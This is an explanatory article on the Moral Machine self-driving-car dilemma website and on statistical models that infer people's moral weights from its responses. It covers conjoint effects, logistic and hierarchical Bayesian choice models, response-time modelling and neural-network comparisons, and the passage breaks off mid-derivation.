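# Learning moral weights from the Moral Machine: computational models of autonomous-vehicle dilemma choices

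## What did the Moral Machine ask, and how does an answer become a number?

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes have failed and somebody is bound to die. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and several other universities opened it in June 2016 to learn what the public expects of such cars. Within eighteen months, it had gathered about 40 million choices from 233 countries and territories. Computer scientists soon used these choices to fit models that infer how much weight each person, country or population gives to features such as age, the number of lives or lawful crossing. They also built voting systems that apply the inferred weights to dilemmas nobody has yet answered. People dispute whether the models are accurate, whether combining them is fair to minorities, and whether any of this work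 should guide a real car. All three disputes depend on what exactly the website asked.

The Moral Machine's dilemmas are based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can flip a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Should the bystander flip the switch?

Philosophers have traditionally used the problem to test ethical principles against intuitions, while psychologists and neuroscientists have used it to study how people decide. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) gives a version for cars, in which a vehicle with a brake failure is about to run over five pedestrians and can avoid them only by swerving into a barrier and killing its one passenger. The paper then changes the details, so that there are three passengers, or two of the passengers are children. The Moral Machine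 automates this kind of variation.

### The game

Judge mode, the main part of the site, shows two pictures of the same emergency. In one the car stays on course, and in the other it swerves. The respondent answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on a picture. The modelling literature calls the two outcomes alternatives. A different group of one to five characters dies in each alternative, while the other group survives.

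The characters come from a set of 20: a man, a woman, a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, a boy, a girl, an elderly man, an elderly woman, a large man, a large woman, a male and a female athlete, a male and a female executive, a male and a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

Scenarios vary in where the characters are as well as who they are. In some, one group is in the car and the other is on the crossing, and the car can avoid the pedestrians only by hitting a concrete barrier, which kills the passengers. In others, both groups are on foot, in two lanes separated by an island. No scenario sets passengers against passengers, since that would require a second car. Pedestrians may be crossing legally on green, illegally on red, or without a signal. When both groups are on foot and there are signals, one lane has green and the other red. Passengers have no legal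 status.

The site's dilemmas remove much of the uncertainty of a real crash. The respondent knows for certain who each character is, such as a doctor or a child, and that the group the car hits will die. Awad and colleagues deliberately left out the option to slow down and stop so that people would face a hard choice.

Each session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them isolate one contrast each, with two dilemmas apiece for gender, age, physical fitness, social status, species and number of characters. The thirteenth is entirely random. The main report on the results, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, *Nature*, 2018), describes the design in full in its supplement.

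To make a gender scenario, the program draws one to five female characters and puts their male counterparts on the other side, so a female doctor faces a male doctor. Age scenarios set a child against an adult, an adult against an elderly person or a child against an elderly person, always of the same sex. Fitness scenarios range from large people through ordinary adults to athletes. For social status, the program ranks characters in three levels, with the homeless person and the criminal at the bottom and doctors, executives and the pregnant woman at the top. The published analysis of status compares only executives with homeless people. Species scenarios put equal numbers of pets and humans on the two sides. A number scenario starts with two identical groups and adds at least one more character to one of them.

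These rules allow 1,421,927 line-ups. Each has 18 versions, because either group can be in the path of a car that stays on course, and there are three arrangements of passengers and pedestrians and three of the signals. This gives about 26 million scenarios. Of the line-ups, 1,168,629 concern number and only 461 concern age, but respondents judged age about as often as number because every full session contains two line-ups of each kind.

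In the random scenario, the two sides are not matched, so each can hold any mix of characters and the numbers can differ. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) reproduces an example with a female doctor and a cat among the pedestrians crossing on a green light, and a woman, a male executive, an elderly man, an elderly woman and a girl in the car. This choice mixes species, number, age, status and legality, and nobody can tell from the click alone which of them mattered. The matched scenarios are much easier to interpret. If a respondent spares three women over three men, the only possible reasons in the scenario are their sex and the three circumstances that can vary in any scenario: who is in the car, who crosses legally, and whether the car has to swerve.

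Respondents judged the dilemmas mostly from icons. They could click a button to read a description of each outcome, and the measured preferences were stronger among those who did. Awad and colleagues conclude that the pictures may have led them to underestimate the effects. But people who read the descriptions may also be more attentive in general, so unclear pictures may not explain the difference. After the thirteenth dilemma, the site showed respondents a summary of their choices beside the average of everyone else's, and they could play again as often as they liked.

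### The size of the dataset

Published figures for the dataset differ, mainly because research groups took their data at different dates while the database was still growing. The first publication to use the data, a conference paper by Noothigattu and colleagues, had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 respondents, or 14 per person. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) reports over 30 million responses as of October 2017. The *Nature* paper by Awad and colleagues reports 39.61 million decisions from 2.3 million self-selected users who visited between 23 June 2016 and 20 December 2017.

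Kim and colleagues report over 3 million respondents, which is more than the *Nature* paper reports at a later date. Websites can't reliably tell new visitors from returning ones, and the two research teams may have distinguished them differently, so the number of decisions is a safer measure of the dataset's size.

By any of these counts, the data cover many people but include few decisions from each. The *Nature* figures work out to about 17 decisions per user, a little over one session, and the site recorded 2.86 million completed sessions. The data are ample for estimating the average opinion of visitors worldwide, but a researcher who wants to learn one person's values usually has only 13 decisions to use.

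### What the answers showed

Awad and colleagues summarised the decisions using conjoint analysis, a survey method in which people choose between options whose attributes vary at random. They report the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in the probability that a group is spared when one attribute changes and the others vary at random. This statistic comes from *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, by Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto.

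The number for age is the share of younger groups that respondents spared in the age scenarios, minus the share of older groups. This calculation needs some corrections because the site did not show all circumstances equally often. Awad and colleagues gave more weight to the rarer signal arrangements. They compared passengers with pedestrians only where there were no signals, and legal with illegal crossing only where both groups were on foot.

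The AMCE for age is 0.49. Since these scenarios always set a younger group against an older one, the two shares add up to 100%, and a gap of 49 points means respondents spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%. The AMCE for staying on course is 0.06, which corresponds to 53% against 47%.

Of the nine preferences the site measured, the strongest were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Respondents moderately preferred to spare pedestrians who crossed legally over those who did not. They also clearly favoured executives over homeless people, athletes over large people and women over men, though less strongly than they favoured the young. The two weakest preferences were for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course.

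The random scenarios also gave results for single characters, measured by how much more or less often respondents spared a character standing alone on one side than a lone adult man or woman. Respondents spared a girl 15 percentage points more often and a cat 16 points less often. The baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman ranked highest. Near the bottom, respondents spared a lone criminal less often than a lone dog but more often than a lone cat.

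The 0.49 for age and the 0.15 for the girl measure different things, so they don't show that youth counts for less in random scenarios. The first compares young people with old people when the two groups face each other. The second compares a girl with an adult when each faces a variety of other groups. An AMCE always depends on the mix of scenarios behind it. Late in the project, Awad and colleagues added a few scenarios that set like against like, such as men against men, and kept them out of the main results. They note that if such scenarios had made up half of the data, the effects for gender, age, fitness, status and species would have been about half as large. For example, a young group survives 75% of the time against an old one and, on average, 50% of the time against another young one, or about 62% overall. The figure for an old group is then about 38%, so the gap shrinks from 49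 points to about 25 without any change in respondents' preferences.

Within the site's design, the estimates hardly change between the first and thirteenth dilemmas of a session, or between pictures on the left and right of the screen. Among the 492,921 people in the analysis of the optional survey, men and women, older and younger people, and conservatives and progressives all leaned the same way on all nine attributes, though the strength of their preferences differed somewhat.

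Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues calculated the nine AMCEs separately for the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, put them on a common scale and let a clustering algorithm group the countries with similar profiles. Three clusters came out:

- A Western cluster holds North America and many European countries.
- An Eastern cluster includes Japan and Taiwan together with Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
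- A Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and a number of territories with French influence.

The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, and the preference for higher status followed the same pattern. Southern countries also showed a weaker preference for humans over pets and a strong one for women and for the fit. The three clusters were about equal in their preferences for people crossing lawfully and for pedestrians over passengers. These differences are in the strength of the preferences, and most countries favour the same side of each contrast.

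Some of the variation follows known differences between societies. Respondents in individualistic cultures cared more about the number of lives, and those in collectivistic cultures cared less about sparing the young. People in countries with stronger rule of law were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in countries with more income inequality distinguished more between executives and homeless people. A country's distance from the United States in Moral Machine preferences also correlates, at 0.49, with its cultural distance in the World Values Survey. Awad and colleagues take these patterns as a sign that the data measure something real despite how the sample was collected, and they make no claim about causes.

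### From a choice to a set of weights

An AMCE averages over people and over everything else in the scenario, so it can't predict how one respondent would choose between a girl crossing on red and two executives in a car. Predicting that requires a choice model, a formula that turns the difference in value between two alternatives into the probability of choosing one of them. Kim and colleagues use a version with three steps, and most later work on the data extends or challenges it.

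The first step is to write each alternative as a list of numbers, its feature vector. Kim and colleagues begin by counting the characters that the alternative spares, together with their circumstances. If swerving saves two elderly men, the entry for "old man" is 2, and if three of the survivors were crossing on a red light, the entry for "red light" is 3. They then translate the characters into more abstract features, using a fixed table of zeros and ones that turns the 24 counts into 18 features. A female doctor counts once under "female" and once under "doctor", and an elderly woman counts under "female" and under "old". What a model learns about "old" from elderly men therefore also applies to elderly women. Noothigattu and colleagues skip the translation and use 23 features: the 20 character counts, the total number of characters, one feature for passenger or pedestrian, and one for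 legality.

The second step gives each feature a moral weight, a number that is positive if the respondent tends to spare characters with that feature and negative if the respondent tends not to. (Kim and colleagues call the weights "moral principles".) The value of an alternative is the weighted sum of its features:

value = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + … and so on through the list.

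The third step turns values into a probability. Let U be the value of swerving minus the value of staying. Then

probability of swerving = 1 / (1 + e^(−U)),

where e is about 2.718. This is the logistic curve. It has the shape of a flattened S, gives exactly 50% when the two values are equal, and approaches 0% or 100% as one alternative pulls ahead. The curve allows for the fact that people are not perfectly consistent. A respondent who slightly prefers one alternative will sometimes click on the other, and this happens more often when the two are close. Noothigattu and colleagues use the same weighted sum with a normal curve in place of the logistic one.

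Suppose a hypothetical respondent has three weights: 1.0 for each human spared, an extra 0.5 if that human is a child, and −0.6 if that human is crossing on red. A car with failed brakes is heading for a child who is crossing legally, and two adults are crossing on red in the other lane. The car can swerve, which saves the child, or stay on course, which saves the adults.

| Feature | Weight | Swerve (saves one child, crossing legally) | Stay (saves two adults, crossing on red) |
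|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.0 | 1 × 1.0 = 1.0 | 2 × 1.0 = 2.0 |
| Children | 0.5 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 |
| Crossing on red | −0.6 | 0 | 2 × −0.6 = −1.2 |
| Value | | 1.5 | 0.8 |

The difference U is 0.7, and 1 / (1 + e^(−0.7)) is 0.67. The model therefore predicts a 67% probability that this respondent will choose to swerve.

If the scenario had no crossing signals, the penalty would disappear, the adults would be worth 2.0 against the child's 1.5, and the probability of swerving would fall to 38%. With the red light back in place, each further adult adds only 0.4 to the value of staying, so the probability of swerving is 57% with three adults and just under half with four. According to these weights, one child who crosses legally is worth between three and four adults who cross illegally. The respondent never stated this ratio, which comes from adding up the weights.

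A weight measures something different from an AMCE, even when both concern age. A child always adds 0.5 more than an adult to the value of an alternative, but the effect on the probability of choosing that alternative depends on how close the alternatives already are in value. In the example, replacing the child with an adult lowers the chance of swerving from 67% to 55%. If the value of swerving were already 3.0 higher, another 0.5 would raise its probability only from 95% to 97%. An AMCE averages such effects over all the scenarios in the design. Researchers fit weights because they can also apply them to scenarios that the design never contained.

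Adding the same amount to the value of both alternatives doesn't change the probability of swerving, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Doubling every weight in the example, however, raises the difference to 1.4 and the probability to 80%, and multiplying the original weights by ten raises the probability to 99.9%. The ranking of the alternatives and the exchange rates stay the same, but the respondent acts on that ranking more consistently. A large weight can therefore mean that a person cares a great deal about a feature or merely that the person answers predictably, so it is safer to compare one respondent's weights with each other than to compare raw weights between two respondents.

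The design of the sessions also determines which weights an answer can reveal. In an age scenario with two children against two adults, the weight per human appears on both sides and cancels. With the weights above and no signals, the remaining difference is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, which gives the children a 73% chance of survival. An answer to that scenario is therefore evidence about the weight on children but not about the weight per human. Evidence about the weight per human has to come from scenarios where the number of humans differs between the two sides. These are the scenarios on number, those on species and the random one, which make up at most five of the thirteen.

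Researchers run the calculation in reverse, starting with the observed clicks and looking for the weights that would have made them likely. These weights compactly describe how someone chose, but not the reasoning behind the choices. Awad and colleagues point out that respondents could weigh all nine attributes or follow a simple rule, such as always letting the car go straight on. A fitting procedure will return a set of weights in both cases.

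The weights alone do not show what is right. Nor can the probability of a choice be read as a degree of value, as Noothigattu and colleagues note about a study of kidney patients. If people prefer a young patient to an old one with a probability of 0.9, it does not follow that the young patient is worth nine times as much to society. In the same way, the 67% in the example (odds of two to one) means that a person with these weights would pick the child about two times in three, not that saving the child is twice as good as saving the adults. Awad and colleagues, who built the site, state that they do not endorse valuing any human above another. In their 2020 article, they add that the responses are not sufficient on their own to inform how anyone programs a vehicle.

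## How can one person's moral weights be learned from thirteen answers?

A single session gives 13 answers, but Kim and colleagues' model has 18 weights, so many different sets of weights will usually reproduce all of one person's answers. Doubling every weight in such a set makes the answers more probable, so the best-fitting weights grow without limit.

Researchers can supplement a person's few answers with information from other people. If most respondents spare children over the elderly, someone who has answered only two dilemmas about age probably leans the same way. The researcher can start from that assumption and correct it using the person's own answers. A hierarchical Bayesian model formalizes this by treating each person's weights as a draw from a group distribution and estimating the distribution and the individual weights at the same time.

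### A theory of how children learn values

Kim and colleagues took this approach from a theory of child development. In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) ask how children come to judge situations that neither they nor anyone they know has faced. Children see few moral decisions, and most of these are ambiguous. Linguists call the same problem in language learning the "poverty of the stimulus". Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that children infer how much weight adults give to a few general principles, which they can apply to anyone, rather than memorising how adults treat particular people.

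The theory has six principles, each tied to a relationship: self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (friends and neighbours who return favours) and indirect reciprocity (members of a wider cooperative community). To find how much one person values another, we add the weights of every principle that covers their relationship, plus any personal attachment. Suppose a woman gives kin a weight of 0.4, her in-group 0.2 and all people 0.1. A cousin from her in-group then counts for 0.7, a stranger from the in-group for 0.3 and an outsider for 0.1. A child who has worked out these three weights can roughly predict how she will treat a cousin the child has never met.

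Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues then assume that people in the same group have similar weights. Each person's weights come from a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the group's average, which is the group norm. The child doesn't know this norm in advance and infers it together with the weights of individuals, so the child also learns something about the other members from each observation of one member.

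Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the idea by simulating a society of 20 agents in two groups. A learner received data on 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, mostly made by its kin and in-group. It quickly recovered the weights of those agents, but its estimates for the other group remained very uncertain. Even 500 decisions average 25 per agent, about twice the thirteen in a Moral Machine session.

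The theory also describes how norms arise and change. In external alignment, learners move their weights towards those of the people they value. A child attached to a parent who values the in-group begins to value the in-group too, and then adopts some of its members' weights. A strongly attached child ends up with the parent's weights, while a weakly attached one ends up near the group's average. In internal alignment, learners adjust their weights to reduce inconsistencies between their principles and feelings. A father who regards gay people as outsiders and then learns that his child is gay can resolve the conflict by giving more weight to people in general.

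In the simulations, a norm hardly changed without internal alignment, but the two mechanisms together could change it quickly. When a quarter of the agents in each generation became attached to a randomly chosen agent, impartial principles outweighed kin and in-group ones after three generations. When agents formed attachments mainly to those they met often, the same change took about ten generations.

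All of this evidence comes from simulation. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues generated the agents' decisions with the same choice formula that the learner used to interpret them. The results therefore show that a learner could infer values this way if people chose according to the formula, but not that children learn this way. The researchers also present their particular mathematical choices as provisional.

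### From characters to a group norm

Kim and colleagues keep the idea of weighted principles and a group norm but leave out the two kinds of alignment. In their model, the norm is the average of a group's weights at one moment, however it came about. They also had to replace the principles of kinship and reciprocity, because the characters in the Moral Machine are strangers to the respondent. The weights instead attach to features of the characters and their circumstances.

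The features come from the table of zeros and ones mentioned earlier, a matrix with 18 rows for the abstract features and 24 columns for the 20 characters and four circumstances, such as crossing on red. Multiplying this matrix by an alternative's 24 counts gives 18 feature values, so the model needs 18 weights instead of 24. Kim and colleagues drew up the table by hand, but they suggest that a later model could learn the features from data, much as children seem to acquire abstract concepts.

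The second layer of the model describes how people differ. For respondent i in group g, the list of 18 weights follows

wᵢ ~ Normal(w^g, Σ^g),

where w^g is the group norm and Σ^g is the covariance matrix, an 18-by-18 table. The numbers on its diagonal are variances, which measure how widely the group's members disagree about each feature. The other numbers record which weights tend to go together. Kim and colleagues expect, for example, that a culture which places a high value on infants will also place a high value on pregnancy. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had left these links out for simplicity.

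Suppose that in some group the weights on infants and on pregnancy both average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that their correlation is 0.8. If we learn from a respondent's answers that her weight on infants is 1.5, the best estimate of her weight on pregnancy rises from 1.0 to 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4, and its standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.3, even if she answered no dilemmas about pregnant women. When a session contains only two dilemmas on most attributes, such correlations can improve the estimate of one weight by using answers about another.

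A Bayesian model also needs a prior, a distribution that states what the researcher considers plausible before seeing any data. For the group norm, Kim and colleagues use a normal distribution centred on zero, so the model starts without presuming that the group favours anyone, not even humans over pets. For the covariance matrix they use the LKJ distribution, which takes its name from the initials of Lewandowski, Kurowicka and Joe. It assigns a probability density to every possible table of correlations, in proportion to

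(determinant of the table)^(η − 1).

The determinant is largest when all correlations are zero and falls towards zero as they get stronger. With η = 1 every table is equally plausible, and larger values of η favour weak correlations. Kim and colleagues set η = 2. With only two features, the density would be proportional to 1 − ρ², where ρ is their correlation, so a correlation of 0.8 would be about a third as plausible as no correlation. With 18 features the prior is much stricter, because 153 correlations have to be compatible with one another, and each has a standard deviation of only about 0.22 around zero. A strong correlation between infants and pregnancy is very unlikely under this prior, so the evidence for it has to come from the data.

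The LKJ distribution covers correlations but not variances, which determine how far individuals can depart from the norm in the model. Kim and colleagues don't report a separate prior for the variances, which makes the fit harder to reproduce.

Bayes' rule puts these parts together:

P(weights, norm, covariance | answers) ∝ P(answers | weights) × P(weights | norm, covariance) × P(norm) × P(covariance)

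The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor is the product of the probabilities that the choice model assigns to people's answers. If a candidate set of weights implies a 67% chance of swerving, an answer of "swerve" contributes 0.67 and "stay" contributes 0.33. The second factor shrinks as individual weights move away from the norm, and shrinks faster if the group's variance is small. The last two factors are the priors. The posterior, on the left, is a probability distribution over all the unknown numbers, so every estimate comes with a measure of its uncertainty.

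### How the norm pulls individual estimates

The effect of the norm is easiest to see with one weight. Suppose a respondent's own answers suggest a weight of 2.0 on some feature, with a standard error of 1.0, and the group has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The model averages the two numbers and counts each in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by the square of its uncertainty. The respondent's answers have a precision of 1 / 1.0² = 1, and the group has a precision of 1 / 0.5² = 4. The combined estimate is

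(1 × 2.0 + 4 × 0.5) / (1 + 4) = 0.8.

Statisticians call this pull towards the group mean shrinkage. How strong it is depends on how much the person has answered and how much the group's members differ:

| Situation | Own answers (standard error) | Group mean (standard deviation) | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 2.0 (1.0) | 0.5 (0.5) | 0.8 |
| Four sessions with the same pattern | 2.0 (0.5) | 0.5 (0.5) | 1.25 |
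| One session, more varied group | 2.0 (1.0) | 0.5 (2.0) | 1.7 |

The full model estimates the group's mean and standard deviation from everyone's answers, so the data also determine how strongly the group norm affects the estimate of each person's weights.

Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average. With the numbers in the first row, it reduces the average squared error from 1.0 to 0.2 if the group really is normally distributed. But it makes estimates less accurate for people with unusual values. If someone's true weight is 2.0, the model will report 0.8 on average, and an estimate from their own answers alone would be more accurate. In the example, this is true of anyone more than about 2.4 standard deviations from the norm, or roughly one person in 70. Shrinkage reduces the average error for everyone else.

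### How well the model predicted answers

Kim and colleagues fitted the model to 1,287 answers from 99 randomly chosen respondents from Denmark. They show the inferred Danish norm, the covariance matrix and the weights of three respondents, whose profiles differ. The model has to estimate 99 × 18 = 1,782 individual weights, more than the number of answers, as well as the norm and the covariance matrix. It can do so only because it assumes that the individual weights come from a shared group distribution. Nobody knows the true weights of these 99 people, so the example can't show whether the estimates are right.

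Kim and colleagues could, however, check the model's predictions. For their main test, they drew 10,000 respondents who had completed at least one session and kept each person's first 13 answers, a total of 130,000 decisions. From this pool they sampled groups of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people. They fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and used it to predict the other five.

They compared the hierarchical model with three simpler ones:

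- Benchmark 1 has one set of weights for everybody, with a separate weight for each of the 24 characters and circumstances.
- Benchmark 2 also has one set of weights for everybody, but on the 18 abstract features.
- Benchmark 3 gives each respondent separate weights on the 18 features and learns nothing about one person from another. Noothigattu and colleagues likewise fit each of their 1.3 million respondents separately.

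The hierarchical model and benchmarks 1 and 2 made better predictions as the groups grew. Benchmark 3's predictions stayed level because it fits each respondent separately, so it can't learn from additional respondents. Kim and colleagues interpret the differences in performance between the models as the gain from each added component. Benchmark 2 differs from benchmark 1 only in its abstract features. The hierarchical model differs from benchmark 2 in giving each person individual weights, and from benchmark 3 in also learning from the rest of the group.

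The last two gaps are harder to interpret than this reading suggests, because only the hierarchical model has a covariance matrix, which links the features. Its better scores might come from the group norm, from these links or from both. A fourth benchmark with a group norm but no links, like the model of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, would have separated the two effects. The gap to benchmark 3 may also overstate the hierarchical model's advantage. If that benchmark starts from a prior centred on zero, as the Danish example does, it has to learn from eight answers that a respondent prefers people to pets. The group norm and benchmark 2 both include such widely shared preferences from the start.

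The size of these gains is hard to determine because Kim and colleagues give the accuracy rates only as lines on a chart, and the groups they tested are small. The largest contains 128 people, so the model learned from 1,024 answers and predicted 640, out of a dataset of tens of millions. If a model gets 75% of 640 answers right in a single test, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points. For a group of four, with 20 answers to predict, it is almost 10 points. Repeated draws would reduce this noise, but Kim and colleagues don't state in the text how many groups of each size they drew.

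Small groups suit the paper's main claim that a model can learn quickly from little data. The abstract of the published version says that the model "rapidly and accurately infers people's preferences". The test supports "rapidly" better than "accurately". With eight answers per person, predictions improved as the group grew, but correct predictions don't guarantee correct weights, since different sets of weights often predict the same choices. The five test answers also come from the same kinds of dilemma as the eight training answers. If the dilemmas appear in random order, there is about a 13% chance that both of a respondent's dilemmas on a given attribute, such as age, fall among the last five. The model then has to rely almost entirely on the group norm and the links.

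The comparison also leaves out more flexible models, which later researchers tried on Moral Machine dilemmas. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used machine learning to improve an interpretable model. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* summarises Kim and colleagues' approach before turning to a neural network.

### One norm or several camps

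Kim and colleagues describe a group as a country, culture or region whose members share customs, but in their prediction test they treated everyone in a sample as one group, regardless of country. The test therefore shows that it helps to pool people who happened to visit the same website, but not that national or cultural norms help, as the theory suggests they would. The national differences that Awad and colleagues found make it plausible that such norms help. A direct test would fit the same respondents once as a single group and once by country, and compare the predictions.

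Using a normal distribution also means assuming that most people in a group are close to the norm and that extreme views are rare. A group might instead consist of two camps. If half of its members have a weight of 0 on some feature and the other half have a weight of 1.0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, as in the shrinkage example, even though nobody has a weight near 0.5.

Prediction tests may not distinguish the normal model from one with two camps. If there are two camps, the earlier respondent, whose own answers suggest a weight of 2.0 with a standard error of 1.0, has an 82% probability of belonging to the camp at 1.0, so the expected weight is 0.82. The normal model gives 0.80. The two models would predict this respondent's next answer almost equally well, even though one describes a group with a moderate norm and some variation and the other describes a split group.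 Anyone who wants to use the norm as a statement of what a society values needs to know which description is true.

A latent-class model assumes that respondents fall into a few distinct classes, each with its own weights, and calculates the probability that each person belongs to each class. Suppose two classes are equally large, and members of one spare the young 90% of the time while members of the other do so 50% of the time. A respondent who spares the young in both of two dilemmas has a 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.25), or 76%, probability of belonging to the first class.

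*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) applies such a model to a related subject, people's preferences among ethical principles for AI systems. A model with four classes gave reliable results on these data, but one in which weights varied continuously from person to person did not. The four-class model fitted better than models without classes. It also scored better than versions with three and five classes on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards good fit and penalises extra parameters. These respondents answered different questions, so the result is weak evidence of how visitors to the Moral Machine divide, but it shows that a continuous spread of weights is an assumption to check. Kim and colleagues assumed such a spread and did not compare their model with one that has separate classes.

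### What response times add

The Moral Machine also recorded how many seconds each answer took, and Kim and colleagues used these times for a second test. They sampled 1,727 respondents from the United States, who had made 22,451 judgments, and inferred each person's weights. For every dilemma they then calculated the probability p that the respondent would swerve, and defined the certainty of the decision as the distance of p from 0.5. A p of 0.67 gives a certainty of 0.17, and the maximum is 0.5. They dropped answers that took more than 120 seconds, because people could leave the website and come back.

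On average, respondents took longer to decide when the model was less certain. Psychologists find the same pattern in many other two-option tasks, where people hesitate when the evidence is evenly balanced. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that their model represents well how people resolve moral dilemmas.

The weights were fitted without the response times, so the test isn't circular. But it would probably come out the same way for any model that separates close dilemmas from easy ones. Most visitors quickly choose five people over five pets and presumably take longer to choose between three women and three men. Benchmark 2, which uses one set of weights for everyone, would predict this too, as would a tally of how respondents split on each kind of dilemma. Evidence for the hierarchical model in particular would have to show that a person's own weights predict their hesitation better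 than average weights do. For example, someone with an unusually high weight on pets should hesitate between people and pets where others don't. Kim and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

The link between speed and certainty also doesn't show that people weigh the features against each other. A respondent who always spares the youngest and ignores everything else can answer age dilemmas quickly and predictably without making any trade-off.

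People can also take a long time for reasons unrelated to a close call. Psychologists often describe choices with a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for one option or the other builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a boundary and the person answers. The average speed of the build-up, called the drift rate v, depends on how far apart the options are in value. The distance a from the starting point to either boundary reflects how cautious the person is. In the simplest version, with a standard amount of noise and a starting point halfway between the boundaries,

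probability of swerving = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av),

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. The first line is the logistic curve of the choice model again, with 2av in place of U. If a = 1 and v = 0.35, the probability of swerving is 67% and the average time is 0.96 in the model's units. A clearer case with v = 1.5 has a probability of 95% and a time of 0.60, so the same person answers more quickly when the choice is easier, as Kim and colleagues found.

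A second respondent might value the options just like the first, with v = 0.35, but be twice as cautious. The probability of swerving would then rise to 80%, and the decision would take about three and a half times as long. A model fitted to choices alone would infer larger weights and greater certainty for this respondent, despite the slower answers. So although each person answers faster when more certain, people who seem more certain can be slower than others, and an analysis that pools all judgments mixes these two patterns. In *Response time modelling reveals evidence for multiple, distinct sources of moral decision caution*, Andrejević, White and colleagues (2022) applied a drift-diffusion model to moral judgement and found evidence that caution itself has several causes.

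Response times are therefore more useful as an input to a model than as a check on it. With both times and choices, a researcher can estimate v and a separately, and so distinguish strong values from careful answering. Kim's 2018 master's thesis, *A computational model of moral learning for autonomous vehicles*, accordingly adds response times to abstract features and group membership as a third aid to learning from few answers.

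Kim, Pescetelli and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Drift-Diffusion Model for Moral Dilemma*, did this with 6,500 Moral Machine decisions by 500 respondents. In their model, the weighted features of a dilemma determine how evidence builds up, and fitting the model separates different sources of uncertainty in a decision. They report that it predicts both choices and reaction times. The work appeared as a one-page abstract, which gives no accuracy figures and doesn't describe the "unexpected results" it mentions.

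## What do simple additive weights miss?

Kim et al. and Noothigattu et al. estimate moral weights differently, but both add them up. In an additive model, crossing on red lowers the value of an alternative by the same amount whether the choice is between a man and a cat or between a girl and an elderly woman. Respondents may care much more about the red light in one of these dilemmas than in the other. A purely additive model can't represent this kind of interaction, in which the effect of one feature depends on another.

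Researchers could add interactions by hand, but the characters and circumstances of the Moral Machine allow more than 11,000 three-way combinations alone. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, narrowed the search with a neural network, a flexible formula with thousands of adjustable numbers. A network can fit interactions that nobody has thought of, but its numbers are hard to interpret. They therefore fitted a network and a simple choice model to the same decisions, looked for dilemmas where their predictions differed, and added features to the choice model to reduce the difference. They then repeated the process, which they call Scientific Regret Minimization because it concentrates on errors that a better model could have avoided.

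### Three choice models and a network

Agrawal and colleagues used 15,226,477 decisions about dilemmas in which the car is empty and both groups are on foot. They began with three choice models:

- "Utilitarian" has one weight for each of the 20 characters.
- "Deontological" ignores who the characters are and has two penalties, one for a side that the car can spare only by swerving and one for a side that is crossing illegally.
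- "Hybrid" has all 22 weights.

The names come from ethics, where utilitarian theories judge an act by its consequences and deontological theories judge it by rules. The names fit only loosely, because many utilitarians would count every human equally, while this model can value an executive above a homeless person. In an earlier conference paper, Agrawal and colleagues also tried a model that gave every character, including pets, the same weight, and it predicted only 57.1% of decisions.

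The network has three layers of 32 units and takes 42 numbers as input: 20 character counts for each side, the car's lane and the crossing signal. Agrawal and colleagues trained all the models on about 80% of the dilemmas and tested them on the rest, so the network couldn't succeed by memorising people's answers to particular dilemmas.

| Model | Adjustable numbers | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
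| Deontological | 2 | 63.0% | 0.631 |
| Utilitarian | 20 | 71.9% | 0.779 |
| Hybrid | 22 | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| Neural network | over 3,000 | 76.8% | 0.833 |

Accuracy is the share of decisions that a model predicts correctly. If we pick one random decision that spared the left side and one that spared the right, the AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model gives the first a higher chance of sparing the left. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

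The choice models did about as well on small samples as on large ones, but the network did badly on small samples and, in the conference paper, overtook them only at around 100,000 decisions. A study of ordinary laboratory size would have favoured the additive model without showing what it misses.

Even with all the data, the network's lead over Hybrid is only 1.2 percentage points, or about 180,000 decisions in 15 million. There isn't much more to gain. Agrawal and colleagues estimate the ceiling by predicting, for each dilemma, whatever most of its respondents chose, which gives 80.4%. This estimate is too high, because the method is always right about a dilemma with only one respondent. The ceiling applies only to models that make the same prediction for everyone, so a model with individual weights, like that of Kim and colleagues, could in principle exceed it.

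### Why compare a model with a model?

The usual way to improve a model is to look at where it disagrees with the data. Let f be the true share of people who would spare the left side in some dilemma, g the choice model's prediction and y the share in the data. The data contain random noise ε, with a mean of zero and a variance of σ², so y = f + ε and

y − g = (f − g) + ε.

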